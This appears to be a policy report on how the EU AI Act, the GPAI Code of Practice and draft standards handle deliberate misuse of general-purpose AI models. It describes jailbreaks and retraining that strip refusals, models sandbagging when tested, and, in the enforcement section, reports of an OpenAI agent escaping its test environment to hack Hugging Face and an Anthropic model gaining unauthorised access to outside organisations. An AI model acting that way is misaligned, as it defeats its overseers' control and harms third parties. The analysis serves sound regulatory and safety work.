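Those who want to start now can point out that a request is only the first of six steps. The Commission could request a standard, watch how the Code works while experts draft the standard, and decide years later whether to cite it. If the Commission instead waits to see whether the Code works before making the request, the drafting time is added to the wait. Until then, it also can't use the fallback in Article 41, because common specifications depend on an earlier request.

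Article 55(1)(a) of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which implies some standardisation of model testing. Without a harmonised standard, each provider has to decide which protocols qualify, and the Commission has to judge these choices case by case. A provider that has not signed the Code has a harder task, because it has to justify its whole approach as an alternative means of compliance.

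A partial standard would avoid some of the difficulty. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so the Commission could first request a standard on subjects where practice changes slowly, such as documentation, incident records or test reporting. It could leave the question of how much dangerous help is too much to the Code until the evidence improves. This seems better than waiting for every part to be ready, provided that Annex Z states clearly what the standard leaves out.

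A reform the Commission proposed on 6 October 2026 could also shorten the wait. It would change the general rules on standard-setting and, The Brussels Times reports, cut the average time from six years to four. The proposal includes clearer deadlines and rules on common specifications, wider use of technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies, and the use of interim results to support conformity. The last two could suit AI models, because testing methods often come from research groups and change faster than formal standards. But Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal, and even at an average of four years, a standard requested in January 2027 would not be ready until 2031.

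## What rules on misuse apply to general-purpose models in the meantime?

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a legal duty under Article 55(1) of the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from intentional misuse. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out in detail how they can meet this duty. Unlike the standards, the chapter explicitly covers weapons and malicious actors, and it requires providers to work out how an attack could happen. But signing the Code is voluntary, and each signatory decides how much risk it will accept.

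### The duty in Article 55(1)

Prighter, a firm that represents AI providers, reproduces the full text of Article 55 on its website. Under the first paragraph, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
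- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The second duty covers risks from the use of a model, whoever uses it, although the paragraph doesn't contain the word "misuse". Recital 110 leaves little doubt that this includes use by criminals, because it lists intentional misuse among the risks that need attention, along with the ways AI could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons.

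The duty in Article 55 suits deliberate misuse better than Article 9 does. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system starts from an intended purpose and treats misuse as a departure from it. A general-purpose model hardly has a single purpose, so its provider starts from the possible harm.

However, the duty applies to few companies. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter said they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Providers of less capable models have to document them and respect copyright, but don't have to assess misuse.

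The definition of systemic risk also excludes much ordinary crime. Such a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it must be able to spread at scale. Almost any chatbot can write the false debt-collection letter from the earlier example, so the pensioners' losses probably don't count as a systemic risk. An AI agent that could hold convincing phone calls with 100,000 pensioners at once might well qualify. Neither set of rules therefore tends to cover everyday fraud with a public chat assistant, because the assistant is usually not a high-risk system and the fraud is usually not a systemic risk.

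### The risks every signatory must treat

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a "framework" describing how it will manage systemic risk, then goes through a full assessment at least once before putting a model on the market.

The assessment begins with a search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples that signatories have to consider include illegal content, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. A provider may conclude that one of these is not a systemic risk of its model. It has no such choice about four others:

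- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents possible, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage they can do.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.
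- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

Loss of control is mainly about the model's own behaviour. The other three risks usually involve a person who means to do harm, so a signatory has to consider such people to complete its assessment.

Signatories must also analyse where a risk comes from, using the Code's list of possible sources. The list includes how the provider releases the model and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. It also includes the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" who might misuse the model, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 mentions only the motivation of people inside the organisation.

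### From a scenario to an estimate

Imagine a provider assessing whether its new model could help a small group with some scientific training to build a biological weapon. Under the Code, the provider would:

1. **Write scenarios (Measure 2.2).** It describes situations in which the risk could materialise.
2. **Gather background information (3.1).** It could study past incidents, interview experts and look at what rival models can already do.
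3. **Evaluate the model (3.2).** It could use question sets, red-teaming or human uplift studies, such as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find abilities that nobody expected.
4. **Model the risk (3.3).** It works out the pathways by which the group could get from the model's answers to an attack.
5. **Estimate the risk (3.4).** It assesses the probability and severity of the harm.

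The fourth step is the biggest difference from the generic process, in which an organisation can rate a weapons attack without tracing how it would happen. Samwald and colleagues avoided the common name for this step, "threat modelling", because the term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

The Code's testing rules have much the same effect as requiring each scenario to describe the attacker, which the Code doesn't do explicitly. Testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the "misuse actors" in the scenario. If those actors could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, the testers have to try that too. Otherwise the model might look safe only because the testers gave up sooner than the actors would. Testers must also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly when it detects a test.

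Teams testing the model need both technical skill and knowledge of the subject, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience. They also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time to test it. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well, unless it is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed or the provider can't find anyone qualified. A provider that can't find anyone qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty.

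The estimate can be fairly crude. One of the Code's examples rates the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high", which is no more informative than an entry in an ordinary risk register. Unlike with an ordinary register, though, a signatory has to produce the pathway and the test results behind the rating.

### Deciding whether to release the model

For each of the four named risks, the provider defines "tiers" based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The provider in the example might set a tier at the point where the model lets people with basic training complete a stage that normally needs a specialist. The provider must also say in advance which safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier than its existing models.

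The provider must also include a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing and safeguards can fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to jailbreak or retrain the model. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, monitoring requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The Code doesn't require any particular one of these. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out all of these usual defences against misuse.

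Signatories must test how well their safeguards work and consider whether people have got round them. In the earlier fraud example, such testing would probably have shown that a filter for openly fraudulent requests wouldn't stop a fraudster who poses as an honest debt collector. Signatories must also consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective. This is the closest the Code comes to modelling an adversary who adapts, but the Code doesn't require an estimate of how many attackers would switch to another route.

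Under the Code, signatories must protect their models from theft by insiders and by outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That description is detailed enough for a provider to plan and test against, but the Code gives no comparable description of people who misuse a model.

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, and it ends when the provider publishes the model's own weights. These exemptions make sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The commitment on safeguards against misuse has no such exemptions, so a provider that publishes its weights still has to consider people who retrain the model.

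### Reports to the AI Office

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report compares the risk with and without safeguards and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to present only the reassuring ones. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model reaches the market. Its copy has no redactions except those required by national security law, while the public sees at most a summary. For their most capable models, signatories generally update the report at least every six months.

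After release, signatories must watch for serious incidents, including in police reports, the media and social media. This could help when victims don't know that a criminal used AI. The deadline for the first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
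| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. Indirect involvement counts, so a provider can't withhold a report just because a criminal made the final decision. The full report must include the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

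### How the Code compares with the risk-management standards

| Question | ISO/IEC 23894 | prEN 18228 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text name weapons? | No | Not in the public part | Yes, as a risk that every signatory must treat |
| Must the provider describe malicious actors? | No | The definitions cover intentional misuse; the detailed clause is not public | Largely, through the list of risk sources and the testing rules |
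| Must the provider model a path to harm? | No | A heading mentions risk scenarios; the details are not public | Yes |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | The organisation | The provider | The provider, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Who checks the work? | Nobody has to | Mainly the provider; an authority can challenge the result | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office |

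The comparison is a little unfair to the standards because the Code covers only a handful of wealthy companies and the gravest risks. A small firm might use ISO/IEC 23894 for an AI system that sorts invoices, and it would have no reason to study how that system could help someone build a weapon. But many of the Code's methods would work on a smaller scale. A company that sells voice-cloning software could describe the fraudsters likely to use it, trace how they would reach their victims, and test its safeguards as a fraudster would.

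### What the provider still decides

The most important choice the Code leaves to providers is where to set the tiers. Two signatories could get similar test results from similar models and still make different decisions about release. The AI Office receives both frameworks, but the Code does not require the Office's approval before release. A company under commercial pressure therefore has a reason to set its limits just above what its next model can do.

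There is little evidence for any fixed limit, so requiring each provider to justify its own to a regulator is a reasonable compromise, provided the regulator has enough staff to question providers.

Providers also choose how many scenarios to write and how much detail to include, since the Code requires only what is "appropriate". A signatory must assess whether its model significantly lowers the barriers to a weapon, but the Code doesn't settle whether the baseline is a world without AI or the rival models already on sale, so providers choose that too. Comparing a model with its rivals can hide a growing total risk.

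The exemption for models that are no riskier than an earlier one deserves some caution, because any model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the safe point of comparison, even if it never went through the full process. The provider must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but the provider itself decides whether it meets these conditions.

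Providers even influence how their own work is judged, because Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what providers of these models accept among themselves. Many measures require the "state of the art", which has to go beyond best practice, and the AI Office will often have to insist that providers meet the higher standard.

### The legal weight of the Code

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission found the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55. The Commission acknowledged that the Code lacks formal performance indicators but considered its reporting commitments sufficient for now. CADE adds that the AI Office should coordinate updates at least every two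 years, so the first is due by about August 2027.

This approval gives no presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard could provide. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main advantage of signing is that signatories know which questions to expect, because the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code.

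### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms, and the Safety and Security chapter applies to them only if they develop a model with systemic risk.

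Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. All three have published the weights of powerful models, which anyone can retrain and run without the developer's monitoring. Article 55 applies to them whenever they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but they have not committed to using the Code's scenarios, tiers or deadlines.

According to the European Commission, the signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could be a good place to agree on what counts as an appropriate scenario or safeguard. Such an agreement could also affect companies that haven't signed, if the Commission came to expect the same from them.

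### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

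The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Monitoring matters most for misuse because it is often the only way to tell a criminal from an honest customer. A company that doesn't answer will get another request and can then face a fine.

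The first known cases involve loss of control, not malicious users. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

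These cases could still affect the rules on misuse, because they raise the question of whether the Act applies before a model is released. Constantin reports that lawyers think a research exemption puts testing outside the Act. But Article 55(1) expressly includes risks from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might struggle to act against a provider that protects an unreleased model badly, even though a thief could do as much harm with it as with a released one. The Code does require signatories to protect unreleased models.

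The AI Office will also find it hard to examine every provider's scenarios and tiers closely because it has so few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The drafters of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. The Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to some problems, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

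The AI Office is also bringing in outside help. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a consortium of the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and the French testing laboratory LNE. Capgemini will model the risks of cyber offence, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand. This could give the AI Office its own estimates to compare with providers' estimates, at least for cyberattacks.

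The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It combines a legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities. The Code divides these into overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. One way to meet the commitment is to put monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or product development. That executive would have less to lose by reporting that a new model gives too much help to someone building a weapon.

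## What would a standard on deliberate misuse need, and who could write it?

A standard on deliberate misuse would have to require providers to describe who might misuse a system, trace how those people could do harm, and test safeguards against users who repeatedly try to get around them. Researchers have already written much of the material such a standard would need, and SC 42 is developing guidance on generative AI that may cover malicious users. But methods for measuring the most serious risks are still experimental, and a standard that anyone can buy cannot include detailed weapons scenarios. The European committee that could give such a standard legal force is also behind schedule, and critics object to its secrecy.

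### What a clause on misuse could require

The existing texts let a provider deal with misuse in a single line. A short clause could prevent that. For the chat assistant in the earlier examples, it might read like this (the wording is illustrative):

1. The provider shall list the kinds of people likely to misuse the system on purpose, with their aims, skills and resources.
2. For each serious harm, the provider shall describe how such a person would get from the system to the victim, including victims who have never used the system.
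3. The provider shall test the system with the methods and persistence of those people, and shall repeat the test after adding a safeguard, letting the testers change their approach.
4. The provider shall identify what other tools those people could use, and assess how much difference its own system makes.
5. The provider shall record the evidence for each rating and what would change it.

The fifth requirement would give an auditor something to check. A provider could meet all five without stating any probabilities, and so avoid the false precision of the US bioterrorism assessment.

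The amount of work would have to depend on the worst harm people could plausibly do with the system. A simple CV-sorting program might take an afternoon, while a chat assistant with millions of users would need weeks of testing. The clause also leaves open the harder question of how much risk is acceptable.

### Texts that a committee could copy

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to supply such text. It surveys the research literature on general-purpose AI and presents the results as short, self-contained entries, each describing a risk source or a measure against risk. The catalogue was produced through the AI Standards Lab, a group that writes material for standards committees. The entries are in the public domain, so a committee can paste them into a draft without permission or credit.

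The entries by Gipiškis and colleagues describe what a risk or measure is, but not when a provider should act on it, so a committee would have to write every "shall" requirement itself. The terminology fits both the ISO/IEC and European standards, because the definition of risk comes from the AI Act and the term "risk source" comes from the international standards.

Several entries bear on deliberate misuse:

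| Entry | Type |
|---|---|
| Bad actors can retrain a model with public weights for harmful purposes, at a fraction of the original training cost | Risk source |
| Tests can miss dangerous abilities, for example because the model refuses to answer | Risk source |
| Retraining a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals | Risk source |
| Frequent, cheap benchmark tests can show when a model needs expert red-teaming | Measure |
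| Training can make a model costly to adapt for malicious use | Experimental measure |
| Safeguards can be built to survive later changes to the weights | Experimental measure |

The third entry matters to companies that adapt someone else's model. A firm could train a chatbot on its own polite customer letters and find that it helps fraudsters more readily than the original did, so a misuse standard should require new tests after retraining. Another entry covers the opposite problem, where too much safety training leads a model to refuse harmless requests, such as those from the honest debt collector.

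Gipiškis and colleagues designed the list of risk sources as a checklist, to make providers less likely to overlook something. Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894 currently serves the same purpose, but none of its seven groups includes a malicious user. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that their list isn't exhaustive either. The entries in the table mostly describe how a safeguard can fail, so a committee would still need to add who the attackers are and what they want.

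Outsiders can't easily tell whether a committee has used the catalogue, because working drafts are confidential and the licence allows copying without credit. ETUC's newsletter of November 2025, which lists current projects in JTC 21 and SC 42, doesn't mention the catalogue.

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted two general texts for developers of these models: ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is also voluntary. The June 2025 version sets out practices for identifying, analysing and mitigating risks, including those of events with "profound consequences".

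A developer that already uses ISO/IEC 23894 can add the Berkeley profile without replacing its process. The Berkeley group can also revise the profile without waiting for national bodies to vote. But both documents are voluntary, so a developer that prefers a one-line entry on misuse can ignore them.

The Code of Practice is the third obvious source. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) calls it a "dynamic testing ground" for the Act's standards.

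### SC 42's project on generative AI

In April 2024 the Chinese national standards body, SAC, proposed that SC 42 write guidance on the risks of generative AI. The proposal form, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), refers to weapons more plainly than any other SC 42 material discussed here. It warns that easy access to knowledge could help malicious users cause harm "without specialized training", and gives the examples of malware and knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

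SAC also identified gaps in the existing standards. ISO/IEC 23894 has no risk sources specific to generative AI and doesn't explain what to consider when estimating likelihood, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for generative AI. The new document would fill these gaps. It would also set out who is responsible for each risk at each stage of a system's life, because holding people responsible for risks they can't control is inefficient. This would help with misuse, because the developer can train a model to refuse, but only the company selling the product may know who the customers are.

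It is uncertain whether the finished guidance will cover malicious users in much detail. They are one of nine concerns listed on the form, along with copyright, leaks of personal data and invented facts. SAC planned to leave attacks on AI systems to ISO/IEC 27090, but the new guidance would still have to cover users who simply ask for harmful help and get it.

The project became ISO/IEC TS 25568, which SC 42 was still developing in 2026. A technical specification (TS) is a document that ISO can publish before a subject is ready for a full international standard. The proposed leader was An Qing of Alibaba, one of the large developers that had not signed the Code of Practice by September 2026. The ISO form set targets of August 2025 for consultation on a committee draft and January 2027 for publication. In November 2025 ETUC still listed the project as an approved work item, a stage before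 the committee draft, so it was probably running late.

Some of SC 42's other projects could supply parts of a misuse standard. According to ETUC, they include a specification on red-teaming (ISO/IEC TS 42119-7) and a framework for reporting AI incidents (ISO/IEC 25870). A shared format for incidents would help most with common misuse, since one provider could learn from frauds another had seen. SC 42 also plans to add terms for AI agents to its basic vocabulary. None of the projects ETUC lists has frontier models in its title.

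JTC 21 has less freedom to start something similar. It has paused proposals outside the Commission's request until the responsible working group has dealt with the enquiry comments on its requested standards. For the risk-management group, that includes all the comments on prEN 18228.

### Is misuse assessment settled enough?

Standards record what a field has already learned. Gipiškis and colleagues quote a passage from the Commission's original request that defined the state of the art as accepted good practice, which "does not necessarily imply" the latest experimental research. The draft standard prEN 18228 also defines it as accepted good practice.

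The words "not necessarily" mean that the definition doesn't forbid a committee from using recent research, but anyone who wants to keep a demanding test out of the standard can argue that the test is immature. There is also a risk of circularity, because a method becomes accepted practice when providers adopt it, and they may wait for it to be accepted before adopting it.

Gipiškis and colleagues regard knowledge of the risk sources in their catalogue as part of the state of the art, but label some of the measures experimental. On that view, a standard could already require a provider to consider people who retrain a model whose weights are public, without specifying how to stop them.

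The first two requirements in the illustrative clause above look ready. Security specialists have described attackers and their routes for decades, and nothing about AI prevents this. Testing with persistent users is nearly ready, because large developers already use red-teaming, although they don't agree on how much is enough. The fourth requirement is the least ready. For fraud, a provider can compare its chatbot with others in a few days. For a biological weapon, even the trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle whether AI helped, so a standard could reasonably require an explained judgment but not a measured figure.

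Setting the acceptable level of risk is a separate problem, and Gipiškis and colleagues consider it the hardest step because it combines technical and moral judgment. They argue that a safety team or its managers shouldn't decide alone, and that the decision should involve finding out what society accepts. Engineers in older industries can often look up a limit in an approved standard, but no such limit exists for AI-assisted weapons.

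The European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards could also be an obstacle, because it calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's "competence or resources". A clause copied from the Code's rules that testers need relevant expertise and enough time would seem to fail that criterion. But the Commission has already cited EN 18286, which is almost entirely about how a company organises itself, so it evidently doesn't apply the criterion strictly.

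Any "experimental" label also needs a date, because models and the methods for testing them have changed a great deal since the catalogue appeared in October 2024.

### Keeping dangerous detail out of a public document

A standard that explained exactly where people fail when they try to make a weapon, and what help would get them further, would be useful to terrorists as well as evaluators. Test designers already face this problem. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a public benchmark can't contain sensitive questions about weapons. Red-teaming by specialists can go further, but it costs more. They describe running benchmarks frequently as an early warning, then red-teaming when the scores rise.

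A standard could follow the same pattern. Its public text would specify when to test, who may test, what evidence to keep and who must see the results. A restricted annex would contain the scenarios, the test questions and the answers that count as dangerous. Evaluators would get access after a background check.

Secrecy would also help keep test questions out of training data. A model trained on leaked questions can score well, or deliberately badly, for reasons unrelated to its real abilities. Gipiškis and colleagues list restricted access and regular replacement of questions among the remedies.

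The legal difficulty with a secret annex is that the public has a right to see a harmonised standard once the Commission has cited it. In the 2009 Heinrich case, the European Court of Justice held that an unpublished annex to an EU regulation could not impose obligations on individuals.

The safest design would therefore put every duty in the public text and restrict only the test material. For example, the public standard could require providers to run "the current reference test for biological risk", and a public authority such as the AI Office could hold that test. Providers would then know their legal duties without the test questions being published.

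Under this arrangement, independent researchers couldn't check whether the secret questions were any good, and the Commission's reviewers also want tests that others can reproduce. Giving a small panel of outside specialists access could partly address these problems. JTC 21 is a poor place to write the restricted material. According to the European Commission, its confidentiality rules protect copyright and stop participants from revealing who said what. Protecting information about weapons is a different task that would need vetted staff and secure storage.

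### Who sits on JTC 21

Who sits on the committee matters because what counts as "reasonably foreseeable" is partly a question of cost. Companies that sell AI have a reason to read the phrase narrowly, and consumer groups to read it broadly.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory has argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and that big technology firms are overrepresented in JTC 21. The European Commission, however, cites a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

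Neither claim is easy to check. The results are on an internal platform, where the list of members shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission's summary doesn't give the number of replies. "Independents" could include consultants whose clients include AI companies, and the campaign group wants consultants to disclose whom they represent. Even an accurate headcount wouldn't show how much each group contributes, because an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on standards can draft more text than a volunteer.

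Some groups outside the technology industry have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafts prEN 18228. ANEC, the consumers' organisation, has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the work on inclusiveness. The EU funds part of this, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, including work unrelated to AI. The European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that far more civil society groups and rights experts take part in AI standards than in standards for other products.

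A committee writing a standard on deliberate misuse needs expertise in misuse as well as a balance of interests. A committee with equal numbers from industry and civil society could still lack anyone who has investigated organised fraud or assessed a weapons programme. The Commission's reply gives no figures for that kind of expertise.

### The October 2025 shortcut

The October 2025 measures gave six delayed drafts to a small group of experts and let a standard skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the suspension of the usual consensus procedure unprecedented. He reported strong opposition from the experts involved and said critics thought the suspension broke the organisations' own rules.

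CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary. It said the small group would consist of experts already active in the committee, the working groups would see each draft for final comments, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. According to ETUC, the committee's chair also worked with the heads of the working groups and projects on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

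Skipping the formal vote on a draft standard is meant to save time, but it could delay changes to the rules on misuse. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, CEN-CENELEC will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose a national body votes for prEN 18228 but asks for a clearer duty to consider criminals in Clause 6.2.2. If the draft passes, the first edition could appear without that change, and providers could rely on it for years. If the draft fails, the committee has to revise it, as it did with EN 18286. A body that wants the change might therefore have a better chance of getting it by voting no.

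### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which writes the risk-management standard. The minutes might show why the working group added the note on intentional misuse. The Commission answered that it didn't hold the documents. By then the campaign group had complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho.

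Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect internal documents, including a list of members and their employers. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with court rulings that require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

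The European Commission then accepted that it had a duty to monitor the process, but defended keeping drafts and minutes secret, arguing that they have no legal effect and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which bar members with conflicts of interest, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

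In April 2026 the European Ombudsman accepted that the reply had clarified the Commission's oversight and the efforts at inclusion. It was still unclear whether the Commission could legally require more openness. The courts haven't decided whether the public interest in finished standards extends to the minutes and lists of participants from their drafting.

According to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026), the decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the request for more transparency from the standards bodies. The two results are compatible, since the Commission may have followed the existing rules and still have reason to improve them. An Ombudsman's request doesn't bind the Commission, but legislators now have an opportunity to act on it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*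 (Adach, 2026) lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the main parts of the Commission's October proposal to reform standard-setting.

Disclosing who drafts a standard wouldn't reveal anything dangerous. If standards bodies published the experts' employers and the reasons for each major change, outsiders could see whether drafters dropped a duty on misuse for lack of evidence or because companies found it expensive.

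### The case for consensus, and who should write the standard

Critics of consensus drafting sometimes underrate the case for it. The European Commission points out that turning law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. That expertise is especially useful for misuse, because providers have the logs that show how people abuse their products and know which safeguards annoy honest customers. A standard written without them might require filters that don't work, and companies could ignore it because standards are voluntary.

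The weakness of consensus is that a working group can end a dispute by deleting the disputed passage. A duty to consider ordinary fraud would probably survive, since few companies would want to oppose it openly. A duty to assess rare and catastrophic misuse is easier to delete, because it costs more and nobody can point to past cases. Other ways of drafting are also open to pressure. Torchio and Goodger cite another report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission while experts were drafting the Code of Practice.

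| Possible author | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Already has a project on generative AI | Its guidance binds nobody and gives no presumption of conformity |
| JTC 21 | Can write a harmonised standard | Needs a request from the Commission, and time |
| ETSI | Has published security requirements for AI | Its work centres on attacks on systems |
| AI Office, with outside experts | Already receives providers' confidential reports | A code of practice gives no presumption of conformity |
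| Research groups | Can publish and revise quickly | Have no authority to set requirements |

No single body in the table is well placed to do everything. Fraud, harassment and similar misuse are familiar enough for SC 42 to cover in its current project, and JTC 21 could later turn the useful parts into requirements. For weapons, the AI Office is the better choice to hold the restricted tests. Vetted specialists would write them, and a public standard would require their use. The Commission could request the public standard first, since a duty to describe attackers and test against them doesn't depend on an agreed measure of uplift.
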